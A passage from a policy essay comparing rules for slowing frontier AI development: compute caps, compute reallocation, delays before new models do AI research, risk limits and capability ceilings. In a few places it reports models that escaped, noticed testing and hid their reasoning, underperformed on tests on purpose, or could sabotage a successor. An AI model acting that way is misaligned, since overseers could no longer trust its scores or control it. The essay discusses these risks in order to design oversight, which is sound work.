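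A cap could leave the United States with a larger effective lead when the lead matters most, if American companies used the delay to protect their models and methods. The AI Futures Project says these companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after one of them trained it.

If only the United States had a cap and China came close to overtaking it, the United States could lift the cap and use its overhang of accumulated chips to move ahead again. The faster developers can catch up after a restriction, the less a temporary cap sets back the country that adopts it. But fast catch-up also makes ending an international cap dangerous.

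The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown in one country can gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. A country acting alone therefore cannot achieve many of the longer delays in the tables unless its rivals decide to slow down too.

### When delay is worth having

A year of delay is more valuable if people can use it well. The AI Futures Project prefers a later slowdown to an earlier one, because more capable models can help with safety research and because mistakes become more dangerous as AI improves. Its members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown should start now, but they agree on one once companies reach the "Automated Coder" stage, when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that stage range from 2027 to 2030.

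This is a serious difficulty for a scale cap, which reduces growth most while methods are improving slowly and least once AI has sped up research. Much of the extra time it provides would come before the period that worries the AI Futures Project most. But an early delay might still be the only one available, because governments that wait for a clear warning may argue about whether it has come, or change their minds, while companies pass more dangerous milestones.

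Time gained early is also useful for work that doesn't depend on better models. Companies could make their models harder to steal and fix the kinds of flaws that let OpenAI's agents escape. Barnett's list for governments includes locating existing chips, stopping smuggling, requiring location checks on new chips, and placing permanent inspectors in AI companies. The United States and China could start exchanging information about data centres and the abilities of their models.

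According to an estimate that Ansari cites, a cap that causes a 2.4-year delay might allow enough time to develop a tamper-resistant chip that counts its own operations, but not for such chips to spread widely. Auditors inside American companies could start much sooner and would gain experience that governments could use in a stricter regime.

Safety researchers can study today's models for years under a cap, but their results may not apply to a model trained with 36 times as much compute. If the cap ended suddenly, they might have only months to check whether the results still hold. A shorter delay followed by gradual growth in compute could therefore be more useful than a longer delay followed by a jump.

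Restraint can also become harder over time. Barnett warns that chips will spread to more places, that people and businesses will depend more on AI, and that AI companies will gain political influence. A cap at today's level would allow all of this to continue. Three years later, a government might understand the risks better and have better inspectors, but companies might be richer and have far more chips, and voters might be less willing to accept a stricter rule.

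For this reason, setting a cap's end date in advance would be risky. Companies would know when to have their chips ready, and the cap would end whether or not the safety work was finished. A government could instead make each increase in the limit depend on specific results, such as security that withstands attacks by state hackers or inspections that reliably detect hidden training. Companies would then have a commercial reason to help produce those results, but also to claim success too early.

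## Other limits that keep revenue but restrict more than the largest run

A scale cap does not restrict the experiments and AI labour that produce better methods, so it might only delay dangerous models. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that would restrict more of this work while letting companies keep selling their products. Its members wrote the rules in about a week and call them tentative. They suggest starting with the simplest rule and moving to more demanding ones as auditors gain experience.

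### Selling all the computing

The simplest rule requires companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers until the government prepares a better one. Auditors measure the share of chip time that goes to customers. Nothing is left for training, so the rule amounts to a training halt. Companies keep their existing revenue and can earn more from chips previously used for research, though prices would probably fall if all the companies sold that capacity at once.

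Checking compliance is fairly easy because any other use of a chip breaks the rule. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with the same access as trusted employees. However, safety research stops too, because auditors would otherwise have to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable. Companies could also stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

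The AI Futures Project says the US government could impose such a rule with almost no preparation. A commenter on the project's post replied that no existing law mentions the allocation of computing. The Defense Production Act comes closest, but Congress wrote it to increase factory production, and a court might not let a president use it to restrict data centres. The commenter estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another commenter answered that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Congress might act that quickly after a disaster, but it would be unwise to plan on one.

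### Dividing the computing

A milder rule would reserve at least 70 per cent of a company's computing for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. The company could use the remaining 5 per cent as it liked.

Because safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, the company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work. If it used the computing set aside for safety to improve its models, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company that must publish everything may keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and start with a safety share of only 5 per cent. It would raise the share once the arrangement was producing safety results without much progress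 in capability.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing for capability research and 19 per cent for customers. If that company had the equivalent of a million H100s, 640,000 would be doing capability research. A scale cap would let all of them continue, and at half their peak speed they could complete a run at the cap of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks. The 70 and 25 per cent minimums would leave only 50,000 chips for capability research, which would need almost eight months for the same run and could do no experiments in the meantime. If the company used only a tenth of those chips for final training runs, its largest run in a year would be about 8×10²⁵ FLOP, less than a sixth of the cap.

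The company might recover some of this through its safety work. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the published research helps capability as much as another 5 per cent of the computing would, which still makes the equivalent of only 100,000 chips in total.

However, a fixed percentage allows more research as the company buys more chips. If the company's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, 5 per cent of it would equal the original 640,000 chips in a little over two years. The AI Futures Project would adjust the percentages when tests showed that models were improving too fast. It also admits that a constant percentage delays progress mostly while models are still relatively weak, when the extra time is less valuable.

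How much a cut in research computing would slow progress depends partly on whether AI labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat the computing for experiments and the computing that runs AI researchers as separate inputs to better algorithms. If both are needed, a shortage of experiments would hold back even very capable AI researchers. If one can replace the other, a company could make up for some of its lost experiments by choosing the remaining ones better.

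A company could also move research outside the firm. It might sell computing power to a customer that uses it to generate training data, then buy that data, or train on the records of ordinary customers' work. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, accepts that limits on inputs are easy to measure but thinks companies could game them fairly easily.

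In November, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed a way to make cheating harder. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long, and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Independent auditors would verify the totals before the company published them. Any research that improved capability would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. Larsen and Dean concede that the definition has many edge cases.

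Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15 per cent of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In the illustration, this limit would leave 150,000 chips for capability research, three times as many as the stricter rule. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable. They aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

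The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would shift resources in a similar way, but only after a company crossed a threshold. In its August report, IFP suggests that governments first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed the threshold would then have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to applications, inference or safety. Little would be lost if the danger never appeared. But someone has to choose the threshold and notice when a company crosses it, and the report leaves open how much time policymakers would have to respond.

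### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

The AI Futures Project's next rule would let companies use AI to do or assist with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could use newer models than the company's own researchers could, so all sales would continue. The rule wouldn't limit computing, so people could still run experiments and train larger models.

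The rule targets the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and there is now better evidence that this loop matters. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI doing research, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A scale cap would barely affect this source of progress.

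According to the AI Futures Project, a nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the computing minimums at first and slower progress later, once AI does more of the research. This timing suits a government that worries most about the later stages. The rule might also win over people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development, because it would change very little if they are right. It would also postpone the moment when a dangerous model could sabotage the training of its successor.

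Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends are much shorter versions of the same rule. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effects are small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

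The delay is about 2.6 times the length of the wait for a 14-day wait and 2.1 times for a 60-day wait. If the 2.1 ratio also held for a nine-month wait, the delay would be about a year and a half, but that extrapolates far from two results from one model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

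Auditors would have to read what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. The project would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised the further problem that it is hard to say when training ends, particularly if a company keeps updating a model. If every update restarted the nine months, the company would have a reason not to fix its older models, but if updates didn't count, it could add most of a model's abilities after the nine months had begun. The commenter also feared that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were well aligned.

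### Limiting assessed risk

All these rules limit a proxy for danger, whereas the AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit danger directly. Several outside organisations would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause a catastrophe, and the government would combine the estimates using the same weights for every company. A company whose combined estimate exceeded the limit would have to reduce its risk, by slowing down or in some other way.

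The AI Futures Project suggests a limit of roughly 1 per cent a month for each company. In its example, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work, and carries a 75 per cent risk of an AI takeover. The regulator aims to reduce that to 40 per cent. Spread over three companies and 18 months, which makes 54 company-months, this gives:

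1 − (1 − 0.40)^(1/54) ≈ 0.9 per cent a month

But the rule is meant to make development take longer. If it took three years instead, the same total risk would allow only about 0.5 per cent a month. The AI Futures Project calls its limit "enormously high" compared with US aviation rules, which allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. It adds that even 1 per cent might be extremely difficult to achieve.

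Under a risk limit, a company might be allowed to move faster if it took precautions that don't count under the other rules, such as choosing a less efficient model whose reasoning people can read or spending more on monitoring. It could keep selling any product that the assessors considered safe enough, but might have to withdraw a model that misbehaved. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz finds this the most interesting of the four proposals, although it is harder to carry out.

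Nobody has yet shown that assessors can produce reliable percentages for an event that has never happened. METR's published risk assessments contain no such numbers. Companies would also press assessors for low estimates. The AI Futures Project warns that monthly limits might encourage companies to be cautious in the short term but neglect long-term alignment research, and that a poor version could displace rules that are harder to game.

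The assessors would need legal powers as well. METR has had deep access to Anthropic, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's post points out that the company can withdraw it. Another commenter contrasts this with banking, where the law gives examiners access that a bank can't refuse. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

Even a compulsory assessment may achieve little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on the centre's staff and tools. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, far less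 than Anthropic spends on research computing in a week.

### Limiting measured capability

A government could instead forbid models that score above a certain level on a set of tests. This would cover progress from any source, including better data and algorithms, so the limit would not have to fall each year as a FLOP limit would. Companies could sell any model below the limit and keep making these models cheaper, though they would increasingly compete on price as they all reached the same level.

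In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross them until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Pachocki has not said what the first limit should be or when it should start.

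The standard formula is:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. A developer can measure perplexity during pre-training and stop before it falls below that minimum. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, which is presumably why Pachocki would add other measurements.

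Broader tests have the opposite weakness, in that a company or a model can do badly on them on purpose. A company near the ceiling would have a commercial reason to train its model to fail certain questions. The AI Futures Project proposes keeping some tests private and having auditors train the model briefly on the relevant tasks. If the model's score then jumped, it probably already had the ability and had underperformed deliberately. AI auditors could also search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

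A model might also hold back on tests without anyone at the company intending it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. This makes a low score harder to trust, though it doesn't show that Astra deliberately scored badly. Scores also depend on the software around a model, as Astra's two very different results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, so a ceiling would have to specify the tools and token budget for every test.

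Amodei favours checkpoints, which are less rigid than a ceiling. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a capability threshold could advance further only with evidence that it had specific safety properties. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ceiling. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

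### What a scale cap does better

A scale cap is easier to state than any of these alternatives except the rule that sends all computing to customers. Its inspectors count operations and don't need to judge whether an experiment improves safety, whether a model is hiding its abilities or how likely a disaster is. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says computing suits such rules because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have much of it. Hidden chips would still be a problem, but Larsen and Dean point out that this is true of almost every other kind of limit.

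A single numerical limit is also harder to use against one company. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for rules on computing in general. If an official took a bribe to ignore a violation, others could later discover it by comparing the records with the limit, but they would have no such evidence of a biased judgment of risk.

The US government has already used its discretion against one developer. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service, because it believed users could get around Fable's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, they could do so by asking Fable to fix faulty code, and older models from Anthropic and OpenAI could find the same flaws. Both models were still unavailable a week later. Mowshowitz criticizes the decision, and officials may have had reasons he didn't know about. But under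 a FLOP limit, they would have had to show that the models' training exceeded it.

A scale cap isn't perfectly neutral, because somebody has to choose the number. If only one company had trained a model above 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a cap at that level would prevent only that company from replacing its best model with another trained at the same scale. Officials could choose the number to target that company, but they would have to choose it openly and apply it to everyone.

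### The case against any slowdown

Slower progress also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants capabilities to improve more slowly, but rejects a pause. His forecast may be far too optimistic, but if it is even partly right, many people could die because of a year's delay. IFP also lists lost economic growth and scientific discoveries among the downsides, and says that no government should take the decision lightly.

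Sceptics can also question whether the danger is as close as supporters of a slowdown think. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR's later finding of a twofold speedup depends partly on internal Anthropic models that outsiders cannot examine. This seems a better reason to demand more reliable data before choosing a severe rule than to reject the audits that would provide it.

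Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says President Trump opposes any binding AI regulation and could veto it. After the midterm elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a veto. Some opponents of regulation distrust the government more than the companies. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post warned that a president could impose such limits by declaring a national emergency, and that governments have an incentive to gain more power.

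Others in the industry might accept a limit on the share of computing used for research, for commercial reasons. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested moving more of Meta's computing from research to inference, and that the investor David Sacks would rather companies spent computing on good products than on a process they might not control. Both positions are compatible with using a larger share of computing to serve customers, though neither implies support for a binding rule.

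The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. China has called the campaign for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, so its cooperation is far from certain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on computing or on AI research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before release might even preserve the lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer recent models to copy.

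This makes a limited American slowdown more defensible than the objection suggests, but it does not support one that lasts many years. Even Lifland, who wants an early pause and negotiations with China, would resume development if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, though as slowly as possible without losing the US lead.

### The options compared

The ratings below are rough judgments for a single country. The preparation times do not include the time needed to pass a law.

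| Limit | Revenue kept | Research restrained | Ease of checking | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale cap at today's level | All at first; slower growth later | Only training runs above the limit | Moderate: auditors add up the computing behind each model | Months |
| All computing serves customers | All existing sales, plus some from freed chips | All training and experiments, including safety research | Easiest: any other use is a violation | Days to weeks |
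| 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | All existing sales, plus some from freed chips | Most capability research | Moderate: auditors check customers' use and published work | Months, including a trial |
| AI research uses only models at least nine months old | All, including sales of newer models | AI's contribution; human research continues | Hard: auditors judge what each model is doing | Months, including a trial |
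| Limit on assessed risk | Products that assessors accept | Whatever creates too much risk | Hardest: assessors have to agree on probabilities | Probably more than a year |
| Ceiling on measured capability | Products below the ceiling | Any work that would take a model above it | Hard: companies and models may underperform | Probably a year or more, to develop tests and agree on a level |
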